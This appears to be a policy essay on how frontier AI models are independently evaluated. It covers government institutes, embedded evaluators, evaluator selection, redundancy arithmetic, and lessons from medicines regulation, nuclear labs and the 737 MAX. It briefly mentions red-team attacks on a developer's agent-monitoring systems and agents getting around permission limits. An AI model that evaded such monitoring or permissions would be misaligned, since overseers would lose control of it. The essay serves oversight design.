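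A White House official similarly told The Information that the three officials were moved because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. An evaluator who is present when the president's advisers decide whether to restrict a model can correct a technical mistake immediately.

The critics' main worry is that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Its influence could also change which dangers the centre looks for. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force, alongside the Pentagon's technology chief. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press he thinks this treats model safety as a matter of national security that calls for secrecy, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

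UK AISI is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It has still kept publishing. In July it released its comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models and said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public. It later reported on its own agents' attacks on outsiders, and it was still publishing in October. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI.

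The British example suggests that an institute can advise the head of government and still publish. In the United States, however, the officials who want to influence the centre's work can also stop its reports. A future British government could order a similar halt at UK AISI, which has already withheld some findings, including its biology results from the joint tests of 2024.

The bill that would double CAISI's budget would also make the centre a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish, but would better protect its reports from suppression only if the law also required the centre to publish them.

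### Evaluators who need an invitation

Evaluators outside government can usually publish without a minister's permission, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual arrangements, in which the developer either agrees to give an evaluator access or commissions and pays for the work. Under both, the developer largely decides what the evaluator tests, how long it has and what it may publish. Payment adds a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client. METR has less of this conflict because donors fund it, though it has accepted free model access and tokens from developers.

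A developer can also choose among evaluators. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five independent evaluators has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer could hire all five confidentially and disclose only one that found no danger, it would have a 67% chance of getting a reassuring report without anyone lying. Publicly recording every evaluation a developer commissions, before the results are known, would remove this advantage.

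In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. Anthropic has since arranged to host evaluators from Accenture and METR.

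Neither promise removes the developer's control. The Associated Press notes that the companies can still limit evaluators' access or do without their assessments, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions have already arisen over publishing the findings.

The value of a second evaluator also depends on who can silence each one. The table uses the miss rates from the earlier fixed-budget example, in which two teams share only agreements and secure systems. The numbers are invented. In the table, whoever controls a team keeps a true warning from the public one time in five, and the last row assumes that two controllers act independently.

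| Arrangement | Danger undetected | Public gets no warning |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled team, one controller | 0.145 | 0.316 |
| One pooled team, two governments that must both agree to publish | 0.145 | 0.453 |
| Two teams, same controller | 0.120 | 0.296 |
| Two teams, different controllers | 0.120 | 0.228 |

A second team adds little protection when the same party can silence both, as when two nonprofits test the same unreleased model under one developer's terms. UK AISI and CAISI answer to different governments, so they are closer to the last row when they publish separately. But a joint report that needs both governments' approval is easier to block than a report by either institute alone.

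### Working inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for how embedded evaluators should work. Its main argument is that an outside evaluator with remote access to a model can't see how the developer uses it. If a company lets its own agents write code, run experiments and operate internal systems, the danger depends on what those agents are allowed to access and who monitors them. An evaluator has to examine the company's live systems to judge that.

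Two short trials came before the pledges. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company didn't know about. METR and Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days during their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but could not query the model involved. These trials show that a developer can host outsiders without great difficulty. They are weaker evidence of what happens when an evaluator wants to publish something against the host's wishes.

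Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators cover at least three areas:

- Monitoring: whether the developer's systems notice harmful behaviour by its own agents, and whether staff act on the warnings.
- Permissions: what the agents may do, and whether they can get around the limits.
- Alignment: whether models behave as intended throughout their development, and whether the training methods that achieve this are likely to work on stronger models.

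Evaluators would work at the company continuously, with the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to give its reasons. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information before publication but could not cut a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would keep control of the text and would say whether any cuts affected the conclusions. That statement seems to be the most valuable term in the proposal, because readers would at least learn that something important was missing.

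The proposal also covers what happens when the developer ignores a warning. A senior employee would be formally responsible for responding to the findings, and the developer would publish its plan for dealing with them. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Evaluators would take the worst unresolved cases to a government only as the practice matures. Until then, a warning could reach no one beyond a body connected to the company, unless the evaluator put it in the next public report.

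Embedding has drawbacks for both sides. Evaluators would see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and might find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they can work for a rival. They also note that nuclear power, banking and meat production have long had inspectors on site. These examples support their claim that on-site inspection is practical, but the law requires companies in those industries to admit inspectors, and in nuclear power and banking the regulator chooses them. An AI developer can, for now, end the arrangement if it dislikes its embedded evaluators.

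### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues are more sceptical of embedding, and cite the proposal by Charnock and colleagues as a sign of where the field is going. They think that if evaluation on developers' terms becomes normal, evaluators will serve developers and neglect the public and the many companies that buy AI products. They propose instead that independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies of experts, check whether AI systems meet set criteria. A separate designation body would decide which organisations qualify and check that they still do, and lawmakers would decide which systems need checking.

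Some proposals for separating who pays from who evaluates draw on arrangements in finance, education, public health and science. An intermediary could collect the money and pass it on to qualified organisations, so the developer under test would no longer choose which evaluator gets paid. This would remove much of the incentive to please a client. But whoever ran the fund or granted licences could punish an evaluator by withholding money or a licence.

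They also want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator tested, so an updated model would need another review. This is a sensible way to keep companies from quoting old results for new models, but it could mean a lot of repeat work when developers update models every few months. Among other things, the paper leaves open how to check products in the settings where people use them and how to keep political conflicts out of the process. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them to Humane Intelligence, the company that worked with NIST on the unpublished exercise. They may therefore have an interest in more demand for independent evaluation, as well as direct knowledge of how findings go unpublished.

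The two proposals are more compatible than this criticism suggests, because an evaluator could work inside a developer's offices while a public body appointed it and a common fund paid it. Charnock and colleagues are right that some risks can't be seen from outside, but a developer that can end the arrangement has too much influence over it, as Kalkar and colleagues argue.

### What the rules push towards

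US federal policy has moved towards testing by the government itself. Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, as a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. The order tells the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

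Classified testing lets the agencies use secret knowledge of real attacks. But five Democratic senators complained on 3 August that the administration's decisions about access to models were unpredictable and opaque, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without explanation. Developers seem to have worried too. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's power, and in its June policy blueprint it called for a stronger centre. A company has good reason to prefer a civilian tester it knows to a security agency that may slow its releases without explaining why.

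American state and European rules favour evaluators outside government. Kalkar and colleagues list the state laws, and the table also covers the national and European arrangements.

| Rule | What it provides | Who picks the evaluator | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government tests up to 30 days before release | The government | In force, voluntary for developers |
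| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Not settled publicly | Signed 29 September, voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of large developers | The developer | Enacted in July, audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State approval of verification organisations | The developer, if it wants one | Passed in September, designation due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors with the state | Doesn't require an audit | Registration due by 2029 |
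| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators for models with systemic risk | The developer | In use, binding only through signature |

Six technology companies signed the White House accord with Trump, but by November the administration had not said how it would check that they complied. If a company chose its own outside auditor and no one checked the choice, the auditor would add little protection against pressure from that company.

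Illinois has the firmest requirement, but it requires an audit, not a test of the model. The law makes large developers publish a safety framework and then hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without checking whether the tests were any good. California's SB 813 lets the state decide who may call itself a verification organisation but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut will choose up to five such organisations for a pilot.

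The EU code has stricter requirements for the model tests themselves. Developers who sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. Both exceptions are understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but under the first, one mistaken assessment could exempt several later models from outside testing.

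If each developer appoints its own evaluator, the most lenient evaluators can end up deciding what reaches the public, as in the earlier example of five developers. Two federal proposals would add a common licence for evaluators. A discussion draft from June would make CAISI the main licensor of verification organisations. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Licensing could keep out careless evaluators. But if the officials who can halt CAISI's reports could also revoke a private evaluator's licence, separate evaluators would have the same weakness they are supposed to make up for.

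### When each guard relies on the others

Having several evaluators may also make each of them less careful. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made this argument about nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people proposed adding guards at these sites. Sagan warned that every extra guard is another person who might help a thief from the inside, and that guards may try less hard if they assume a colleague will catch what they miss. Managers who feel better protected may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

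Adding a second evaluator helps unless both evaluators become much less careful. If one evaluator working alone misses a danger 20% of the time, two evaluators with independent errors do better together as long as each misses it less than about 45% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to about 31%. Miss rates could well rise that much if each evaluator runs only the automated tests and assumes that somebody else is doing the weeks of elicitation by hand.

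It is hard to find good evidence that evaluators skip checks because they assume someone else has done them. The closest case is probably the open internet connection that both Irregular and Anthropic overlooked for months. Each may have thought the other had checked, but an outsider could not easily tell this from a simple mistake. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, described a related risk to the Associated Press. If the government encourages companies to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders, he said, it is unclear what role the government's own testing plays.

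Developers that treat an incomplete outside test, such as UK AISI's test of the GPT-5.5 safeguards, as a full check may also release models sooner or spend less on their own checks.

Unlike guards, evaluators can publish under their own names. If UK AISI reports a dangerous ability that METR tested for and missed, METR's reputation suffers, so METR has a reason to be thorough even when it knows others are testing the same model. This incentive is weaker in a joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3, which doesn't say which institute ran which test. Two evaluators who study different subjects don't put this pressure on each other, because neither can show that the other missed something.

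## Designs that pool some parts and separate others

A mixed design pools the parts of an evaluation that are expensive to repeat and separates those where a second team is most likely to notice a mistake. Evaluators who share a harness already do this without much planning, and in the four designs below the division is deliberate. Medicines regulators, nuclear weapons laboratories and aviation authorities have used similar arrangements, and their experience gives some evidence of where the designs fail.

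### Shared access, separate tests

One body, probably a government institute, makes a single agreement with the developer on which versions of the model the evaluators get, for how long, and what they may publish. That body then vets the evaluators' staff and gives them accounts on secure computers. Each evaluator brings its own tests, runs them in a workspace the others can't read, and writes its own report. Nobody compares results until every report is in.

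A single secure site saves most of the fixed costs of access and security, and makes it easier to show evaluators material that developers don't want to send out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of a team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Kalkar and colleagues point to the "data vaults" in the EU's Digital Services Act, which limit what outside researchers can copy and keep.

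The weakness is that every evaluator depends on the same access. If the developer connects them all to a faulty version of the model, like the early o1 that had trouble calling tools, their scores will agree but all be too low. Each evaluator can reduce this risk by first reproducing a few of the developer's own results.

A bad contract is harder to repair. A clause that lets the developer delay publication would hold up every evaluator's findings, so the agreement should give each evaluator the right to publish under its own name. It also needs a way to settle disputes about access. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with the final say. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding information.

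### A common core plus private tests

In this design, the evaluators agree on a small set of tests and on the settings, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and the scoring rule. Each evaluator runs these tests in its own harness and records its results before learning anyone else's. Each spends the rest of its time on tests that only it has seen.

Shared core tasks do more to help evaluators resolve disagreements than to save money. Suppose evaluator A reports that a model solves 60% of its private hacking tasks, and evaluator B reports 30% on its own. If both measured about 40% on the core, A's private tasks are probably easier or test different skills. If A measured 45% on the core and B measured 25%, their set-ups probably differ, and they should compare prompts and tools before anyone debates how dangerous the model is. With 40 core tasks, they could conclude very little from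 a gap of two or three tasks.

The International Network's guidance already covers comparability, so evaluators wouldn't have to invent a method for it. According to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. That also seems a good way to choose the core tests, since a test that couldn't change anyone's decision isn't worth repeating.

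A fault in a core test affects every evaluator that uses it, and a core that many people handle is more likely to leak into training data. Replacing part of the core each year would reduce the risk of leaks, though evaluators would need to keep some old tasks to compare scores across years. The core may also grow, because officials like numbers they can compare and may keep asking for more until evaluators have little time left for private tests.

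### A lead evaluator and a checker

The lead evaluator gets most of the budget and does the slow work, such as weeks of elicitation. A smaller evaluator has the same access to the model and chooses its own tests. It submits a dated report before reading the lead's. The two then exchange reports, investigate the differences and publish both original reports alongside any joint conclusion.

The design costs less than two full teams, and the order of the steps matters a lot. Someone who reads a finished report first tends to check the claims in it. They may well find a wrong number but are less likely to notice that nobody tested the model with a certain kind of tool, because nothing in the report draws attention to it. A checker who examines the model before reading the report has to decide independently what could go wrong.

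A design with a lead evaluator and a separate checker fails if the checker has too little time. A checker with three days may find nothing, and a minister may read that as confirmation of the lead's reassuring result. The report should state what the checker could have detected in the time it had. Developers may also dislike waiting for two reports, and there will be a temptation to let the checker comment on the lead's draft instead of writing its own report.

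### Evaluators the developer does not choose

A public body keeps a list of qualified evaluators and assigns them, by rotation, by lot or through a competition that the developer doesn't judge. Kalkar and colleagues work this out in some detail for organisations that a common fund would pay:

- Evaluators bid by submitting a plan of the tests they would run.
- A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks the plans for quality, expertise and security, and compares prices only among those that pass.
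- If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work or picks the best bid.
- The developer can object to a conflict of interest or a missing skill, but can't pick a replacement.
- The fund pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, whatever it finds.

They also want a reserve that pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

The argument for assigning evaluators to developers rests partly on the history of credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI developer may be able to do the same with evaluators. Suppose five evaluators miss 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of dangers. A developer who knows which is the most lenient can choose the one that misses 30%, while one drawn by lot would miss 20%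 on average. If the developer picks the two most lenient and their errors are independent, both miss a danger 7.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on average for two drawn by lot.

Assigning evaluators by lottery or rotation has drawbacks. A lottery makes little difference if only two teams can test a model for dangerous biology, and a purely random draw could assign that work to a hacking specialist. A fixed rotation is easy to predict, so a developer could time a release for a lenient evaluator's turn. Each newly assigned evaluator also has to learn the developer's systems. Neither method corrects assumptions that the whole pool shares. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and hold similar views about AI risk.

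### What 100 units can buy

The earlier budget model can be used to compare some of these designs. A government has 100 units to spend on assessing one AI model, and any team working alone spends 20 of them on fixed costs. A pooled team has 80 left for testing. As before, there is a 10% chance that the danger lies in its blind spot and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that the team misses it anyway. When there are two teams, an alarm from either stops the release, and their blind spots are independent unless otherwise noted in the table.

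| Arrangement | Units left for testing | Chance that the danger goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled team | 80 | 0.145 |
| Two fully separate teams | 30 each | 0.154 |
| Two teams that share fixed costs but not methods | 40 each | 0.091 |
| The same, with half of the blind-spot risk common to both | 40 each | 0.116 |
| The same, with independent blind spots and a quarter of each team's work on a common core | 40 each | 0.109 |
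| A lead and a checker that share fixed costs | 60 and 20 | 0.103 |

As in the earlier 100-week example, two teams beat one only if they share the fixed overhead. Having both run the common core wastes some effort, because the model assumes that repeating a core test finds nothing new. A checker does almost as well as a second full team. Even a checker with 10 units, working alongside a lead with 70, would lower the miss rate from 0.145 to 0.119.

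As before, the gain comes from the teams having different blind spots. If neither team had any, the two sharing teams together would miss 5% of dangers, the same as the pooled team, and splitting the budget would gain nothing. A government that pays for a second team should therefore try to make sure it works differently from the first.

The last row may be too optimistic, because the earlier caution about dangers that only appear after weeks of elicitation applies most to the checker with 20 units. When half the blind-spot risk is common, the two sharing teams lose their advantage once coordination uses about 12 of the 80 testing units. The any-alarm rule also roughly doubles the false alarms, which makes the procedure for handling disagreement important.

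### Two teams for one medicine

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU usually applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee of experts from the member states appoints two of its members to assess the application, each with a team drawn from national regulators. The company's preferences play no part in the choice, according to the *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026).

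Both teams' reports are due about 80 days after the start. The committee can appoint some of its other members as peer reviewers, who look in particular at points where the two teams differ. By day 120 the committee agrees on a single list of questions for the company. The teams then write joint reports, and the committee gives its opinion by day 210, not counting the time the company takes to answer. So the teams form their views separately and then pool them, much as a lead and a checker would.

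EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025) sets criteria for choosing the two team leaders, such as scientific competence and experience, and committee members put themselves forward. Companies can ask EMA for scientific advice while they are developing a medicine, and the expert who coordinated that advice might find it hard to judge the result impartially. At least one of the two team leaders must therefore not have coordinated advice on the same product. A similar rule for AI evaluation could stop an evaluator who helped a developer design its safety tests from being the only judge of them.

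Other countries add a further check. According to *Assessing the credibility of a drug’s effects*, the Dutch regulator evaluates a medicine and the lead teams' reports before the committee meets, even when it leads neither team.

The law requires only one lead assessor and allows a second. When staff were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic, EMA replaced the second team's first report with a critique of the lead's, as Palmi and Castelnovo explain in *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities*. From May 2021, the lead's report arrived on day 80 and the critique on day 95. EMA also dropped the peer reviewers but kept the discussion between the teams. These measures were temporary, and the 2026 guidance again sets the same deadline for both teams' reports, which suggests that EMA has restored the full second report.

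EMA kept a full second assessment for COVID-19 products, gene and cell therapies, very complex applications and re-examinations, as exceptions to the new procedure. The agency apparently thought this was worth the staff time when a mistake would do the most harm or when the lead assessor was most likely to make one.

EMA has continued to pool simpler work. Its *Key achievements in 2025* describes a two-year trial in which a single lead assesses some of the less complex biosimilars, which are medicines closely modelled on an approved biological one. The agency expects no loss of quality. The two assessment teams can now also write documents together. In another trial, described in EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026), companies filled in the factual sections of the assessment reports to reduce duplication. This saves time, but if both teams start from the company's summary, an error in it could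 mislead both. For veterinary medicines, EMA's *Recommended submission dates* (2024) has the second assessor comment about two weeks after the lead's report, so critiquing that report is the ordinary procedure.

None of these changes came with a published comparison of how many errors each procedure catches, and there seems to be no public figure for how often EMA's two teams disagree. The closest evidence is a comparison of EMA with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines separately. A study by both agencies found that they reached the same initial decision on 91% of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA And FDA Claim 'High Concordance' In Approval Decisions*. When they differed, it was mostly because they drew different conclusions about efficacy from the same data or because the company had given them different clinical data.

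High agreement is likely when most applications are good. If each agency independently turned down 10% of applications, they would still agree 82% of the time. At the same rejection rate, 91% agreement implies a correlation of 0.5 between their decisions. Much of this correlation is probably healthy, because both agencies should reject a bad medicine, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much comes from shared good judgement and how much from shared mistakes.

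The EMA procedure is only a partial guide to AI evaluation. Neither EMA team repeats the company's clinical trials, so both judge the same evidence, while AI evaluators can produce their own. The procedure is therefore evidence that separate analysis is practical on a fixed timetable, but it is less informative about the value of separate tests. AI evaluators should also be somewhat cautious about copying EMA's practice of saving second teams for hard cases, because they may find easy cases harder to recognise. A biosimilar has a well-studied reference product, but even a minor update to a model could give it a new ability.

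### Weapons laboratories that check each other

Los Alamos and Livermore both design American nuclear weapons. Livermore opened in 1952, nine years after Los Alamos, and the two competed for decades. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and the laboratories have since depended on computer models, experiments on components and old test data. They can no longer settle a disagreement about a warhead by testing it, so it has become more important to have a second group of experts who can understand and challenge a design.

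The US nuclear weapons laboratories share secure systems, classified data and some very expensive facilities, but keep their design teams and much of their modelling separate. Each laboratory answers for the weapons it is responsible for. Federal law requires the directors to use "red teams" that include experts from the other laboratories in the yearly assessment of the stockpile. The directors report in their own names, and the secretaries of defense and energy must pass those reports to the president unchanged. A similar rule would have been useful at CAISI in 2026. The officials who received its assessments could still have kept them from the public, but they couldn't have altered what the president saw.

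*Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* is a 2015 National Academies study for the agency that runs the laboratories. Its committee judged peer review there to be in good condition overall but was more worried about design competition, which had largely lapsed. It recommended new competitions that would extend to building prototypes. Similar reasoning applies to AI evaluation. People who only review other people's work may gradually lose the ability to do it themselves, and a checker who has never built a hacking test will be worse at spotting a bad one.

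This is expert judgement, and secrecy makes it unlikely that a count of the errors one laboratory caught in the other's work will appear. The laboratories also share a sponsor and much of their test data, and in 2015 the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel were partners in the firms that managed both. So the laboratories have several common sources of error despite their long rivalry and separate design teams. The example shows that governments can keep two expert teams going inside one secure system for decades, at considerable expense, when they think the stakes justify it.

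### The 737 MAX and borrowed certificates

The aviation case shows what can happen when regulators rely on one assessment. Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, and Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA did much of the checking. Other regulators then relied largely on the American certificate to approve the plane, under agreements that save each country from certifying every aircraft from scratch. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

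Many authorities had approved the MAX, but their approvals probably amounted to little more than one evaluation of its MCAS software. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents hadn't presented the software as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA's specialists didn't know enough about it. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The reviewers thought that staff who fully understood it would probably have demanded closer scrutiny.

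A separate European certification in 2017 might have caught this, but Europe's regulators would also have started from Boeing's documents, which were incomplete. Independent analysts can't correct for documents that leave out the dangerous part unless they also test the aircraft themselves.

After the second crash the authorities acted separately. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself and carry out a broader review, and it made its own test flights in 2020. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. The main repairs were the same, but EASA let pilots switch off a false stall warning in a way that the FAA did not, and it got Boeing to commit to making the sensor system more reliable.

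The extra reviews took about two more months and led to modest changes beyond those the FAA required. They also meant that passengers outside the United States no longer had to trust the regulator that had made the original mistake, though this benefit is hard to measure. But the regulators did this work after two disasters, under worldwide scrutiny. Before the crashes, few people would have supported EASA spending months repeating the FAA's work.

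An AI institute that relies on a partner's test can rarely repeat all of it. It could instead test a few critical items itself and insist on being told about any later change to the model. It should also publish which of its conclusions come from its own tests and which come from the partner's.

### When the evaluators disagree

Separate tests will produce conflicting results, and evaluators can best deal with these if they agree on a procedure before they start. The first step is to exchange dated reports, ideally through a neutral party that holds them until both are in. Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to record their plan before testing, explain any changes, and separate the tests they planned from those they added along the way. This also guards against the drift towards a partner's result.

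Once the reports are open, the evaluators should start with the easiest checks: confirming that they had the same model version, comparing token limits, and grading a sample of each other's transcripts. These checks would probably settle many disputes. For any that remain, the evaluators can rerun the tests together, starting from identical settings and changing one at a time, as the Network did in its hacking exercise.

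Evaluators whose results differ should also check whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose a model completes an attack in three of ten attempts for evaluator A and in none of ten for evaluator B. If their set-ups were equally good, all three successes would go to the same evaluator about 21% of the time. The evaluators would do better to spend a week running thirty more attempts each than debating prompts.

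Averaging the two results would usually be a mistake. If a model really did break into the network for A, it has that ability, and B's failures don't cancel it. The evaluators should therefore use the joint rerun to look for reasons why A's successes might not count, such as a leaked solution, a forbidden shortcut or a scoring fault. If they find none, A's result stands, and B has learned that its elicitation was too weak. This reasoning applies less well to behaviour, such as how often a model lies to users, because both evaluators' runs are evidence of the frequency.

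The developer should be able to point out factual errors but should have no vote. EMA sends both teams' first reports to the company for information only, and states that they are not the committee's position. If the company appeals against the final opinion, EMA appoints different lead assessors, who have about 60 days and may use only the data the committee had at the time. Appointing new assessors would also be a good idea for AI, but limiting them to the earlier data would be less sensible, since a new evaluator can settle many disputes by running another test.

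Some disagreements will remain, and the evaluators should publish them. *Assessing indications for herbal medicinal products* notes that EMA publishes the dissenting opinions of its herbal medicines committee. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel that had no part in the original evaluation, and keep unresolved disputes visible in the record. A useful dissent can be short, as long as it names the finding, gives the reason for doubting it, and describes the test that would settle the matter.

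A government that publishes dissent still needs a rule for deciding whether to allow a release. EMA's committee seeks consensus and votes if it can't reach one. The threshold was at least 17 votes at a time when the EU had 27 member states, according to *Current european regulatory perspectives on insulin analogues*. Because the rule is known in advance, nobody can choose one to suit the result. For dangerous abilities, the rule should not be a majority vote, given how badly majorities did in the earlier examples.

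A better rule might let any single alarm pause a release while the evaluators rerun the test. The two teams that share fixed costs together miss 9.1% of dangers. If each raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models, independently, they will pause 19% of safe releases. Suppose the rerun clears four out of five false alarms but also wrongly clears one in twenty real ones. The government would then stop 3.8% of safe models and miss 13.6% of dangers. A pooled team that reran its own alarms with the same accuracy would stop 2% of safe models and miss 18.8% of dangers. The rerun removes most of the false alarms that come with having two teams and keeps much of the protection, if the people who run it are willing to confirm real dangers.

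The rule also needs a deadline and a default for cases where the rerun is inconclusive. The default could depend on whether the release is reversible. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so it might release the model with tighter safeguards while the evaluators keep working. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the release should wait.
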